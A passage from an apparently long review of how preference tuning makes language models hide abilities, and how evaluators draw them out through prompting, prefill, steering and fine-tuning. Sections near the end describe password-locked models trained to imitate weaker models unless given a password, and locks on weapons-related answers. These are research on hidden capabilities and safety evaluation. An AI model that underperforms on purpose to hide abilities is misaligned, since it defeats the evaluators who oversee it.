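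The gates help explain how the same training can create an ability and hide it. Without a default "no", the model answers yes too often for a yes to be informative. The default fixes this, but it also makes the model miss injections that do not suppress the gates enough. The refusal direction appears to be a separate obstacle, because the gates still work after it is removed.

The experiments don't establish how much of this circuit is new. A short DPO run on 5,000 general preference pairs was enough to produce discrimination in OLMo, so the SFT version may already have contained much of what discrimination requires.

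### Denials in other models

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, released in 2025, detected and named injected concepts in about 20% of Lindsey's trials at the best settings. He also tested unreleased "helpful-only" variants of Claude models, trained by Anthropic to avoid refusals. If refusal training hides the ability, these variants should do better. Some did, and the variants of Sonnet 3.5, Haiku 3.5 and Opus 3 detected significantly more injections than they falsely reported. Others had many false positives. The variants differ from the released models in more than refusals, so comparing the two is weaker evidence than removing one direction from an otherwise unchanged model.

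Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found signs of detection inside a model that almost always denied an injection. They steered Qwen2.5-Coder-32B while it processed the first turn of a conversation and stopped before asking whether there had been an injection, so any evidence of it had to come from stored activations. The model's probability of answering yes was 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% without one.

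They then used the logit lens, which converts a layer's activations into probabilities for the next word, as if the model had stopped there. After an injection, the probability of "yes" approached 100% around layers 58 to 62 of 64, then dropped sharply in the last two or three.

The researchers suggest three possible causes, none of which they tested. Human feedback may have penalised the model for claiming unusual abilities, the pretraining text may have contained few examples of AI systems with such abilities, or the question may be so unfamiliar that the model answers "no" by default. The results from Gemma favour the first explanation, but nobody has checked whether Qwen uses the same kind of gates.

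When a longer prompt explained how a model could access its earlier activations and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper, the probability of answering yes rose to 39.9% after an injection but only to 0.8% without one. The added text does not reveal whether an injection has happened, so the prompt is reasonable under the definition used here. Eliciting the ability with a prompt is also more direct evidence that the model has it than eliciting it by altering the model.

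The same text had the opposite effect on Llama-3.3-70B. Its false positive rate rose to 97%, and its balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates with and without an injection, fell from 75.2% to 37.9%. Qwen reached its best balanced accuracy, 84%, when asked whether any concept seemed "particularly salient" after a passage of meaningless filler text. Persuading a model that introspection is possible is therefore not necessary and does not always help.

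### Is it only a bias towards "yes"?

An injection might make a model more likely to answer yes to any question. *Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) showed that this happens in Llama-3.1-8B. At one setting, the model seemed to detect injections with 97.3% accuracy, but the same injections moved it just as far towards "yes" on questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Across 40 settings, the shift towards "yes" on the detection question and the shift on these unrelated questions had a correlation of 0.999.

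The researchers then replaced the yes-or-no question with one asking which of ten sentences had received the injection. The model was right up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% by chance, so it had usable information about the injection. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT) (2026)* also reports that yes-or-no questions are misleading in small models, and that the ability appears in models with as few as 2 to 3 billion parameters when it is measured without this bias.

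Larger models seem less prone to a general bias toward answering yes. Lindsey found no increase in yes answers to unrelated questions in Opus 4.1. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, used harder controls that resembled the injection prompt. At one of the better settings for detection, Qwen3-235B reported feeling as though it had hands in 29% of trials, and in 16.3% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported real injections more often than it gave either of these answers, so bias explains only some of its answers at that setting. At many other layers, it was as likely to report an injection in a different model as in itself.

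The evidence from Gemma is also hard to explain by a single push towards "yes". Macar and colleagues subtracted one concept's vector from another's, then injected the difference and its negative separately. If detection depended on one direction, at most one of the two injections should trigger it. For pairs of easily detected concepts, both injections triggered detection 23.3% of the time. Resetting the 200 features that most strongly promote "Yes" had no measurable effect on detection.

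### What the model is detecting

Even a real ability to detect injections may not be introspection in the ordinary sense of examining one's own thoughts. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that introspection in a strong sense requires a model to represent its own states as states. A simple program could detect many injections without doing this, by printing a warning whenever its activations grew unusually large.

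The researchers added trials in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a certain concept, but didn't alter its activations. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported an injection in these trials. When the possible answers were a manipulated prompt, an injection and no intervention, neither model could reliably tell manipulated prompts from injections. They may have been reacting to anything unusual instead of recognising interference with their activations.

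When Qwen3-235B correctly reported an injection but named the wrong concept, it guessed "apple" 74.8% of the time. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the model can detect that something is unusual without knowing what it is. A default "no" can still hide this ability, but detecting an anomaly is more modest than the word "introspection" suggests.

It may also be specific to this kind of test. *All Quiet on the Neural Front (2026)* describes injecting states associated with pain into language models. The injections changed behaviour, and the models could be trained to name the states without error. But without that training, the models reported the states no more often than in matched controls, apart from one difference of 2.2 percentage points.

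The trained vector did not improve other forms of self-knowledge in Gemma. Adding it reduced how often the model recognised that someone else had written part of its answer, from 36.3% to 16.1% of cases. On a set of general knowledge questions, it also reduced how often the model mentioned hints that had changed its answers, from 37.5% to 21.5%. Responses in both tests were about half as long as without the vector, so the vector may have made the model more assertive without giving it better access to its own workings.

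## How do we know preference tuning is the cause?

A failure in a finished assistant does not show which stage of training caused it. To blame preference tuning for a default gap, a researcher needs two scores from before that stage and two from after it. If E is performance under elicitation and D is performance by default, then

change in gap = (E_after − D_after) − (E_before − D_before)

If a gap between default and elicited performance appears only after preference tuning, then tuning created it. If the gap existed before, tuning widened it if it grew, and the tuned model inherited it if it stayed about the same. All four scores (default and elicited, before and after tuning) are needed because the gap can also shrink when the ability itself gets worse. Few studies measure all four, so most of the evidence is less direct.

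### Calibration before and after tuning

The effect of tuning on a model's confidence is unusually well measured. A model is calibrated if, for example, the answers to which it assigns 70% probability are right about 70% of the time. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 drew attention to the loss of calibration by plotting it before and after post-training. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), an overview, cites that report for the finding that instruction tuning and RLHF harm calibration even when accuracy improves.

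Researchers usually sort a model's answers into groups by confidence and calculate the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ (n_m / N) · |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

Here N is the total number of answers and n_m is the number in group m. A model that is 90% confident in every answer but right only half the time has an ECE of 0.4.

*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025) compared seven base models with their tuned versions on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test. The base models had calibration errors of 0.02 to 0.07, and the tuned versions had calibration errors of 0.33 to 0.66. Gemma-3-27B's calibration error rose from 0.04 to 0.48, while its accuracy fell from 49.4% to 47.8%. The tuned versions were far more confident but not much more accurate. However, the comparison covers everything the developers did after pretraining, so it doesn't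 isolate the effect of preference tuning.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical reason to suspect preference tuning in particular. The loss used in pretraining and SFT penalises miscalibration, so a model that gives 70% probability to answers that are right only 60% of the time can reduce its loss by lowering those probabilities. RLHF and DPO do not correct miscalibration in this way.

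The earlier formula for perfect preference tuning shows how large the effect could be. Suppose the reference model gives an answer 70% probability, such answers are right 70% of the time, and 70% of raters prefer that answer to the alternative. With β = 0.1, tuning multiplies the answer's odds by about 4,800, raising its probability to 99.99%. With β = 0.5, its probability rises to 93%. In both cases, the probability is now well above the 70% rate at which such answers are right.

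### Comparing successive checkpoints

Some developers release a version of their model from each stage of training, which lets researchers see when a behaviour changes. Nakkiran and colleagues tested the base version of Mistral-7B, one after SFT and one after both SFT and DPO. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning and used the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence. The DPO version was clearly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated.

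In Tulu 3, the decline started earlier. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked four versions of the 8-billion-parameter model 22,267 factual questions. They counted an answer as confident if the geometric mean of its token probabilities was at least 95%.

| Version | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Share of confident answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
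| Base | 6.5% | 0.28% | 4% |
| After SFT | 13.3% | 1.16% | 8% |
| After DPO | 21.3% | 2.79% | 12% |
| After reinforcement learning | 24.6% | 3.83% | 13% |

SFT and DPO raised the share of wrong answers by similar amounts. The exact figures need replication, because two tables elsewhere in the paper contradict each other on whether tuning raised or lowered Mistral-7B's accuracy.

Differences in prompt format can also make training look more harmful than it is. When Huang and colleagues gave tuned models the plain prompt format they had used for base models, the rise in confident errors shrank by about half in Mistral-7B, two thirds in Qwen3-8B and 85% in LLaMA-3-8B. They nonetheless attribute most of the rise to changes in the models' parameters.

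Checkpoint comparisons are most convincing when they rule out a training stage as the cause. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested whether OLMo 3 models could tell fabricated statistics from sound ones. The score was +0.02 after both SFT and DPO, where zero means no discrimination, so the weakness was already present before DPO. The study did not include the base model, so SFT or pretraining could be responsible.

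It is harder to prove this way that a stage is the cause, because successive stages differ in data and amount of training as well as method, and each starts from the result of the last.

### Changing one ingredient

Researchers can separate these factors by retraining the same model several times and changing one thing at a time. The OLMo-3.1 experiments on concept injection used this method, and their most informative result was that shuffling the preference labels removed the effect of DPO.

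For calibration, *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the same data with SFT, GRPO and DPO. Calibration error was 0.034 after SFT and 0.135 after GRPO, and the DPO model behaved much like the GRPO model. But the starting model's developers had already used GRPO on it, so the experiment shows that SFT can repair calibration and that DPO did not repair it. It does not show that DPO damages a well-calibrated model.

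*Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) reports that SFT can also significantly degrade calibration on its own. Label smoothing, which trains the model towards slightly less certain targets, reduced the calibration error.

A single retraining run is weak evidence, because small choices can change the outcome. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) describes two DPO runs on a Llama model, one labelled as putting harmless examples first and the other as putting harmful ones first. The model refused 29.5% of harmless requests after the harmless-first run and 74.8% after the harmful-first run.

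### CapTrack and the second round of tuning

Thede and colleagues compared SFT and DPO across many abilities, using CapTrack's tests of ability (CAN), default behaviour (WILL) and reliability in carrying out instructions (HOW). They further trained seven released assistants from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 4 to 80 billion parameters, on mixtures of general data and either legal or medical data. Each model received SFT on 60,000 examples, DPO on 126,000 preference pairs, or SFT followed by DPO. They then ran tests built from 28 benchmarks and reported each result as a percentage change from the model's starting score.

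Some of the damage did not show up on standard benchmarks. After legal training, the 80-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.4% higher on MMLU-Pro and 0.7% higher on a common test of instruction following, but its multilingual robustness fell by 16.4%.

SFT caused the most drift in all three groups of tests. To check whether the data were responsible, Thede and colleagues repeated the comparison with the same number of examples, mix of subjects, learning rate and batch size. The average change was still larger with SFT (−12.66%) than with DPO (−2.71%).

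DPO also reversed some of the losses from SFT. After legal SFT, the Llama models' answers covered 14.1% less of the expected information than before. After subsequent DPO, they covered 4.8% more than the original models' answers. DPO reduced the decline in instruction following from 13.5% to 1.7%. Thede and colleagues caution that such recoveries could be superficial, for example if the model pads its answers.

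The choice of reference model may also have contributed to the recovery. The researchers report using the original release as the reference model for DPO. If they did so even when DPO followed SFT, the objective would have favoured the original model's behaviour, and some of the recovery may have had little to do with the preference data.

One of the WILL tests is similar to a test of whether models ask clarifying questions. The researchers cut off the end of a long prompt, including the question the model was supposed to answer. After legal SFT, the Gemma models' score for responding to these incomplete prompts fell by 54.9% and the Llama models' by 17.5%, because they refused more often. The score separates attempts to respond from refusals, so it does not measure how often a model asked for the missing question.

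All seven models were already assistants when the study began, so it measures the effect of a further round of tuning, not the first. DPO's effect may have looked mild partly because the developers' own training had already established the habits that preference data tend to reward. The first round of preference tuning could have had a much larger effect.

### Scaling the weight change

Another method treats the effect of training as something a researcher can turn up or down. If θ_base and θ_tuned are the parameters before and after training, the simplest version builds a series of models with parameters

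θ(λ) = θ_base + λ · (θ_tuned − θ_base)

λ scales the parameter update from preference tuning, so λ = 0 gives the base model and λ = 1 gives the tuned one. If a failure grows with λ while the prompts stay the same, the change in parameters is causing it. Jang and colleagues provide this kind of evidence for Qwen2.5 and OLMo-2, where sampling error rose with the size of the update.

Hu and colleagues mainly used a variant that moves between the two sets of parameters along an arc. Calibration got worse as the tuned model's share, λ, increased, but much of the damage came near the end. On a set of reasoning tasks, the tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B had an accuracy of 50.7% and a calibration error of 0.198. At λ = 0.9, accuracy was 51.0% and the error was only 0.074. The tuned model's accuracy on these tasks therefore did not depend on its overconfidence. Performance collapsed beyond λ = 1, so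 the researchers could not use the method to test what more of the same training would do.

The method can attribute a change only to the training between its two endpoints as a whole. A series that runs from a base model to a finished assistant therefore can't separate the effects of SFT, preference tuning and any reinforcement learning. Thede and colleagues scaled a DPO update by itself in Llama-3.1-8B and found that both legal performance and unwanted drift grew with the size of the update. But that update was again a second round of tuning, applied to an existing assistant.

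### Comparing internal features

A model's activations can show whether it still holds information that its answers no longer reflect. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, to tell true statements from false ones. In OLMo-3, the probes made fewer errors on the SFT, DPO and final versions than on the base model, which means post-training made the truth easier to read from the activations. But a probe learns from labelled examples, so its success does not prove that the model uses this information when it answers.

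Boughorbel, Dalvi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, looked for features that preference tuning had added. They compared Google's assistant Gemma-2-9B-it with a version tuned further by SimPO, a preference-tuning method that does not use a reference model. Their tool, a crosscoder, learns a single set of features for two models, along with a vector for each feature in each model. They scored every feature by

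Δ = ½ · [(‖d₂‖ − ‖d₁‖) / max(‖d₁‖, ‖d₂‖) + 1]

where d₁ and d₂ are the feature's vectors in the two models. A score of 0 means that only the first model has the feature, 1 means that only the second has it, and 0.5 means that it is equally strong in both. No feature scored below 0.1 or above 0.9. This fits the view that preference tuning mostly changes how a model uses features it already has, although the researchers examined only one layer.

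They then compared each assistant with the base model and found 113 features unique to Gemma-2-9B-it and 92 unique to the SimPO version. They report that the share of features concerned with managing hallucinations was 68.5% lower in the SimPO version, but the counts are so small that this means roughly one feature rather than four. The method can also mistake shared features for unique ones, though the researchers tried to correct for this. They acknowledge that the method cannot prove that a change in features caused a change in performance.

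Changing a feature and observing what the model does gives better evidence. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) did this with refusals in *Base LLMs refuse too*. Three base models refused an average of 48% of 100 harmful requests, while their chat versions refused 90%. Both groups refused 3% of harmless requests.

Adding the refusal direction to the base models' activations raised their refusal rate on harmful requests above 88%, even when the direction came from the chat model. Removing it almost eliminated refusals in Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B. Chat training evidently strengthened a mechanism that these base models already had.

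The base models might have picked up refusals from ChatGPT transcripts or artificial training examples, since developers now put more than ordinary web text into pretraining. The third model, LLaMA 1 7B, was trained on web data from before ChatGPT and still refused about half of the harmful requests. But removing the refusal direction did not stop it from refusing, so chat training may have changed the mechanism more in that model. The rise from 48% to 90% reflects chat training as a whole, so the experiment does not measure how much preference tuning contributed.

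### Grammar that models know but do not report

A model's probabilities can also seem to reflect more knowledge of grammar than its answers do. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (Chen and Jumelet, 2026) tested this with 121,305 pairs of sentences in 101 languages. The sentences in each pair differ by one inflection, as in "many details remain" and "many details remains". A model passes the direct test if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. In the other test, it has to answer which sentence is correct.

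Subtracting accuracy on the question from accuracy on the direct test gives the following gaps, in percentage points, for the largest model in each family:

| Model | Gap in base version | Gap in tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.4 | 21.9 |
| TinyAya 3.35B | 21.7 | 19.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11.0 | 5.4 |
| Qwen 3 30B | 9.0 | 9.5 |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.2 | −6.2 |

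The base models already had the gap, and languages with a larger gap before tuning tended to have a larger one afterwards (correlation 0.603). Chen and Jumelet conclude that the problem arises in pretraining.

The average gap shrank from 11.8 points in the base models to 8.7 in the tuned models because accuracy on the direct test fell from 81.9% to 78.3%, while accuracy on the question stayed at about 70%. On 14.5% of all pairs, Gemma 4's base version was right and its tuned version was wrong, while the reverse was true of only 2.9%. The pairs that the tuned version newly got wrong were mostly ones on which the base version's preference had been weaker. Some of the decline may come from the format, because the researchers scored base models on plain text and tuned models inside a chat template.

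The developers have not published their training recipes, so the results cannot separate the effects of preference tuning from those of SFT. The two tests are also different tasks, so the difference between their results is not strictly a default gap. Even so, the gap is as large or larger in most of the base models, so preference tuning is not needed to explain it.

### Created, widened or inherited

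The grammar gap is the clearest case of a trait that predates preference tuning. Other such traits are OLMo 3's weakness for fabricated statistics and the habit of refusing harmful requests, which later training made much stronger.

In Tulu 3, SFT opens a gap between confidence and accuracy, and preference tuning widens it. In OLMo-2, SFT narrows the model's random choices and DPO narrows them further, adding about as much error as SFT did. Both effects seem to depend enough on the data and the choice of SFT examples that each stage's share could differ in another model.

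Miscalibration in the Mistral-7B lineage is the best candidate for a gap that preference tuning creates, because the version before DPO was much closer to calibrated and the theory predicts the change. But this is only one lineage, and nobody retrained it with the preference labels shuffled. Gemma's default denial of injected concepts also emerges after pretraining, but the experiments did not identify which training stage causes it.

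In Shaikh and colleagues' experiment, models timed their clarifying questions worse with more DPO training, while SFT had no detectable effect. This points to preference tuning as the cause. But the experiment measured only what the models did by default, so it remains unresolved whether they kept the ability to ask at each stage.

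## Which methods bring the unused ability out?

An evaluator who suspects that a model has an unused ability can start by rewording the prompt and, if that fails, change the model itself. The table lists eight methods, from least to most intrusive.

| Method | What it changes | Access it needs | Default it can overcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit instruction | The request | Ordinary use | The request gave no cue for the behaviour |
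| Examples in the prompt | The text before the request | Ordinary use | The model mistakes what kind of answer should follow |
| Different answer format | The form of the answer | Ordinary use | A habit tied to one form of answer |
| Prefill | The first words of the answer | An interface that accepts a partial answer, or the model's weights | A habit that depends on how the answer opens |
| Repeated sampling with selection | The number of attempts | Ordinary use, plus a way to recognise good answers | A behaviour that is rare but not too rare |
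| Steering | Activations | The weights | A habit that depends on a few internal directions |
| Fine-tuning on demonstrations | Parameters | The weights or a fine-tuning service, plus good examples | A habit that no known prompt overcomes |
| Reinforcement learning | Parameters | The same, with a reward in place of examples | A habit that the model sometimes breaks by chance |

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay on safety evaluations, describes two common approaches. Developers either prompt a "helpful-only" model, which does not refuse requests, or fine-tune a model on the capability they want to measure. Fine-tuning can overcome defaults that prompting does not, but it makes it harder to tell whether the model already had the ability before that training.

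### Changing the prompt

An explicit instruction works when the model can already carry out the behaviour and only lacks a cue for it. Requiring GPT-5 to ask eight questions doubled its accuracy on ambiguous searches. Instructions help much less when the model can't act on them, as when GPT-4o's random choices stayed badly skewed even after the prompt warned it about its past bias.

Sometimes the evaluator needs to remove text from the prompt instead of adding it. Greenblatt and colleagues cite earlier research in which some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. Leaving out that introduction would be enough to get better answers from such a model.

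Adding examples to a prompt can bring out an ability that a description of the task does not. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, Hou (2026) tested a base model with 1 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The model answered 0.23% of the problems correctly when given only the question, and 0.08% when the prompt described the required answer format. Adding three examples to the prompt with the format description raised accuracy to 18.3%. With the format description alone, 62.6% of the responses had the right format, but many were meaningless, including one that just repeated the question.

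Three examples are too few to teach a model arithmetic, so the model must already have had the skill. Preference tuning did not cause this failure, because the model was a base model, which simply continues text, and the examples made a worked solution the natural continuation. Examples may be less effective against a default that later training has reinforced. Greenblatt and colleagues trained one model to answer multiple-choice questions badly even when the prompt included an example with the correct answer.

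For the trip request, the examples would need to include both vague requests answered with questions and clear requests answered directly. Otherwise the model might ask questions even when the request is clear.

Changing the answer format helps when a model's habit is tied to one format. Verbalized sampling, for example, asks the model for several answers with their probabilities. In a more artificial case, Greenblatt and colleagues built a model that solved mathematics problems well in English but badly in Spanish with plain-text notation. An evaluator who tested it only in Spanish would underrate it, and translating the problems into English would bring the ability out. But a new format can also change the task, as when a model describes a distribution instead of sampling from it.

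### Writing the first words of the answer

A model generates each token based on the ones before it, so its opening words can commit it to one kind of answer. An evaluator could start the reply to the trip request with "Before I plan this," and let the model continue. This makes a clarifying question more likely, but the evaluator has then largely decided for the model whether to ask one, as with an instruction to ask.

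Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested how much a model's opening word affects its accuracy. They compared a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model with a version they had trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. On 120 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the base model was right in 10.0% of attempts and the trained version in 19.3%. The trained version consistently opened with "Alright". When they forced the base model to open with the same word, its success rate rose to 13.2%, an increase equal to 35% of the gain from training.

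The trained model then picked the next token wherever the two models' top choices differed, and the base model wrote everything else. The trained model supplied only about 4% of the tokens, but the success rate rose to 18.4%, recovering about 90% of the gain. More of the benefit therefore came from later tokens, which a prefill can't set, than from the opening. Simple rules for inserting words such as "Wait" did not reproduce the gain either.

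Prefill also requires knowing which words to start the answer with. Zhang and colleagues knew that "Alright" was worth trying because they had already seen the trained model's answers. An evaluator with only the untrained model would have to guess which words to try.

Outside evaluators may also be unable to use prefill on some closed models. Anthropic's documentation page *Prefill Claude's response* recommends the method for improving Claude's performance but notes that it does not work with extended thinking. In *FMAPI Anthropic endpoint rejects requests with trailing assistant message*, the forum user cormierjohn reported that Databricks' service for Claude Opus 4.7 rejected a prefill with the message that the model does not support it.

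### Sampling many times

If a behaviour has probability p on each attempt, n independent attempts all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that it appears at least once is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A behaviour with a 2% chance per attempt therefore has about an 87% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of appearing at least once in 100 attempts. The table applies the formula to three rates of asking from the earlier examples with β = 0.1: the reference model's rate, the rate after tuning when 45% of raters favour the question, and the rate after tuning when only a third do.

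| Rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 87% | More than 99.9% |
| 0.3% | 3% | 26% | 95% |
| 0.002% | 0.02% | 0.2% | 2% |

Preference tuning can therefore make a behaviour too rare to find by sampling.

Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts* that the formula also gives too high a figure when the rate varies between prompts. Suppose a model asks a question 4% of the time on half of all vague requests and never on the other half. Its average rate is still 2%, but 100 attempts at each request would produce a question on only about 49% of requests.

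A good answer among 100 attempts is useful only if someone can recognise it. Without a checker, a common way to choose is to take the most frequent answer, but this rejects the answers that show an unused ability, because the model rarely gives them. If the model asks about the destination in 2% of its attempts and writes an itinerary in the rest, this method selects the itinerary, and more sampling makes that result more certain.

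In Bay and Yearick's study, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model attempted each of 500 mathematics problems 256 times. At least one attempt was right on 88% of the problems, but the most frequent answer was right on only 45%. The accuracy of the most frequent answer hardly improved after about 64 attempts.

A checker does better only if it is accurate. Hou drew 32 answers to each of 512 GSM8K questions from the base model, using the three-example prompt. A single answer was right 20.9% of the time.

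| How Hou chose among the 32 answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Perfect checker | 77.2% |
| Checker with 10% of its verdicts reversed | 53.1% |
| Most frequent answer | 45.5% |
| Checker with 30% of its verdicts reversed | 28.7% |
| Checker that looks only at format | 21.3% |

Small errors do so much damage because bad responses outnumber good ones. Suppose 2% of responses are good, and a judge accepts all of those and 5% of the rest. Out of 1,000 responses, it accepts 20 good ones and 49 bad ones, so only 29% of the accepted responses are good. Drawing more samples does not change that share. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) derives the general result that false acceptances hardly matter with few samples but limit success with many.

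A program can easily find the responses that contain a question, but it would also have to judge whether the request needed one. The models that Zhang, Knox and Choi trained to ask questions judged this only slightly better than chance. Sampling also doesn't change the model, so the next user who makes a single request will probably still get the itinerary.

### Steering

Steering can work well when a default depends on a few internal directions. For example, removing the refusal direction made Gemma report many more injected concepts. In other cases, the results depend heavily on how researchers choose the intervention and when they apply it.

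In *Query-Adaptive Neuron Steering for LLMs*, Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026) first found the neurons in Qwen2.5-3B that were most active for each MMLU-Pro subject and amplified them by set amounts. Overall accuracy rose only from 31.6% to 32.9%. Chemistry gained 5.3 percentage points, but philosophy lost 5.0. The team then trained a small network to choose the amplification for each question, and MMLU-Pro accuracy rose by 1.1 to 6.9 points in seven models.

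The timing of an intervention matters too. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) studied nine pairs, each a base model and a reasoning model built from it. For each pair, they trained 5 to 15 vectors that made the base model do things such as check a result or backtrack. While the base model wrote, they used the reasoning model's activations to choose which vector to apply and when.

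When the reasoning model came from reinforcement learning, steering only about 5–12% of the base model's tokens recovered about 76% of the reasoning model's advantage. When the reasoning model came from SFT on another model's solutions, steering recovered 11%. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly taught the models when to use skills they already had. But the base model could not have made these gains by itself, because the steering depended on a second model that had already learned when to use each skill.

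Steering is not always worth the extra access to the model it needs. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) notes that prompting competes with common steering methods, and sometimes beats them, when text quality is taken into account. Steering vectors trained on a task can be much stronger, and *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) cites evidence that they can match full fine-tuning. But training a vector on the task may also add ability that the model did not already have.

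### Fine-tuning on demonstrations

To find out how well fine-tuning elicits an ability, researchers need models whose hidden abilities they know. Greenblatt and colleagues introduced password-locked models for this purpose in 2024.

The researchers trained a capable model to give good answers when the prompt contained the password, "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!", and to imitate a much weaker model when the password was missing or wrong. For programming, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model learned to write code like a 1-billion-parameter model unless it saw the password. The researchers then tried to recover the full ability without using the password.

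The researchers used five tasks: writing code, solving competition mathematics problems, explaining errors in code, answering multiple-choice questions, and applying chains of simple functions to short lists of digits. For tasks with long answers, training repeatedly on a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred demonstrations, which the researchers suggest is because a single letter carries less information than a long answer and is easier to memorise.

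Training on demonstrations from one area of mathematics also unlocked the others, and demonstrations could unlock abilities that the researchers had locked with a different password. On multiple-choice questions, how far the effect spread depended on the subject.

But poor demonstrations limited how much ability came back. When the demonstrations came from an older, weaker Llama model, the locked models outperformed it but often remained far below their own performance with the password. Adding more demonstrations did not remove the limit, because the locked models also learned the mistakes in the examples. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens the conclusions of a Claude 3 safety evaluation that relied on demonstrations from an earlier Claude model.

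In a control experiment, training a locked model on a few of the weak model's own poor answers slightly raised the locked model's accuracy on two of the four main tasks. Some of the recovery may therefore come from further training disturbing the lock, whatever the examples contain, though this explains only a small part of the effect.

*The Elicitation Game* (ICML 2025) compared elicitation methods on such models. The researchers hid two abilities: writing programs and answering multiple-choice questions related to weapons of mass destruction. Some models had an ordinary password lock, and others had a tougher one based on circuit-breaking, which disrupts the internal representations a model needs for a certain kind of output.

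Fine-tuning worked best overall, examples in the prompt and prefill worked moderately well, and steering did not work. On the multiple-choice questions, prompting methods recovered the hidden ability under both kinds of lock, especially when combined. On programming under the tougher lock, only fine-tuning worked, either on the task itself or to reduce refusals. The researchers recommend fine-tuning whenever an evaluator has the access to do it.

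Fine-tuning can also elicit much of an unused ability by changing only a few parameters. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (NeurIPS 2025) reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to 50% of the performance gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Recovering 95% took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters. Across several types of task and model families, the share recovered followed a logistic curve as the number of trained parameters grew.

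A hundred numbers cannot hold much new knowledge, so they must mostly give access to what the model has already learned. *Bits That Count* measures information and similarly finds that a few bits from one example can unlock much of a model's maximum performance. But some of the gap may be trivial. Hou's base model had near-zero accuracy until it saw three examples, and a few parameters might be enough to fix that kind of problem.

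### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning needs a way to score what the model writes but no demonstrations, so it can avoid the limit that poor demonstrations place on performance. However, the model must already produce the desired behaviour at least occasionally, because training can't reinforce an answer the model never writes.

In GRPO, a group of answers that all earn the same reward has no effect on training. If each answer succeeds with probability p, the chance that a group of eight contains at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)⁸. That chance is about 80% when p is 18.3%, about 15% when p is 2%, and only 0.6% when p is 0.08%. Hou estimates that training with the 0.08% prompt would use 6,400 groups to get about 40 useful ones.

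When Hou trained the base model with only the question in the prompt, accuracy started at 0.23%. After 80 steps, it had reached 8.9% in one run and 1.3% in another that differed only in its random seed. With three examples in the prompt, accuracy rose from 21–23% to 47–50% over 200 steps. A better prompt can thus make a behaviour common enough for reinforcement learning to strengthen it.

The password-locked models showed the same dependence. In one method, Greenblatt and colleagues had a locked model write 640 answers without the password, trained it on the best 64, and repeated this 50 times. This recovered most of the hidden ability in writing code and explaining errors. In mathematics, the method worked much less well when the locked model had learned to imitate a very weak model, because the locked model hardly ever found a correct solution. When the locked model had learned to produce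 random tokens, reinforcement learning could not recover the ability. Starting with a few mediocre demonstrations often led to high accuracy in fewer steps.

This limit applies to what the model can produce during training, which may change as training goes on. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* argues that strengthening simple steps can let a model combine them into solutions it had never produced. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) proposes a curriculum, a planned sequence of training problems, to help the model learn to solve those it never solves at first.

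Reinforcement learning also tolerates an unreliable checker better than selection does. When Hou reversed 10% of the verdicts at random, two training runs kept 91% and 106% of the gain from accurate rewards, while choosing among 32 answers kept only 57%. If the checker reverses a share ε of its verdicts, the expected reward for an answer is

(1 − 2ε) · c + ε

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. With ε = 0.1, correct answers earn 0.9 on average and wrong ones 0.1. Within each GRPO group, correct answers therefore still come out ahead on average, and the random errors largely cancel out over many groups. Selection has to rely on a single round of verdicts.

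Rewarding the wrong thing does far more damage. When Hou rewarded only the format, the model produced the right format 97% of the time but kept just 16–30% of the accuracy gain. Similarly, rewarding every response that contains a question would probably produce a model that asks about everything.

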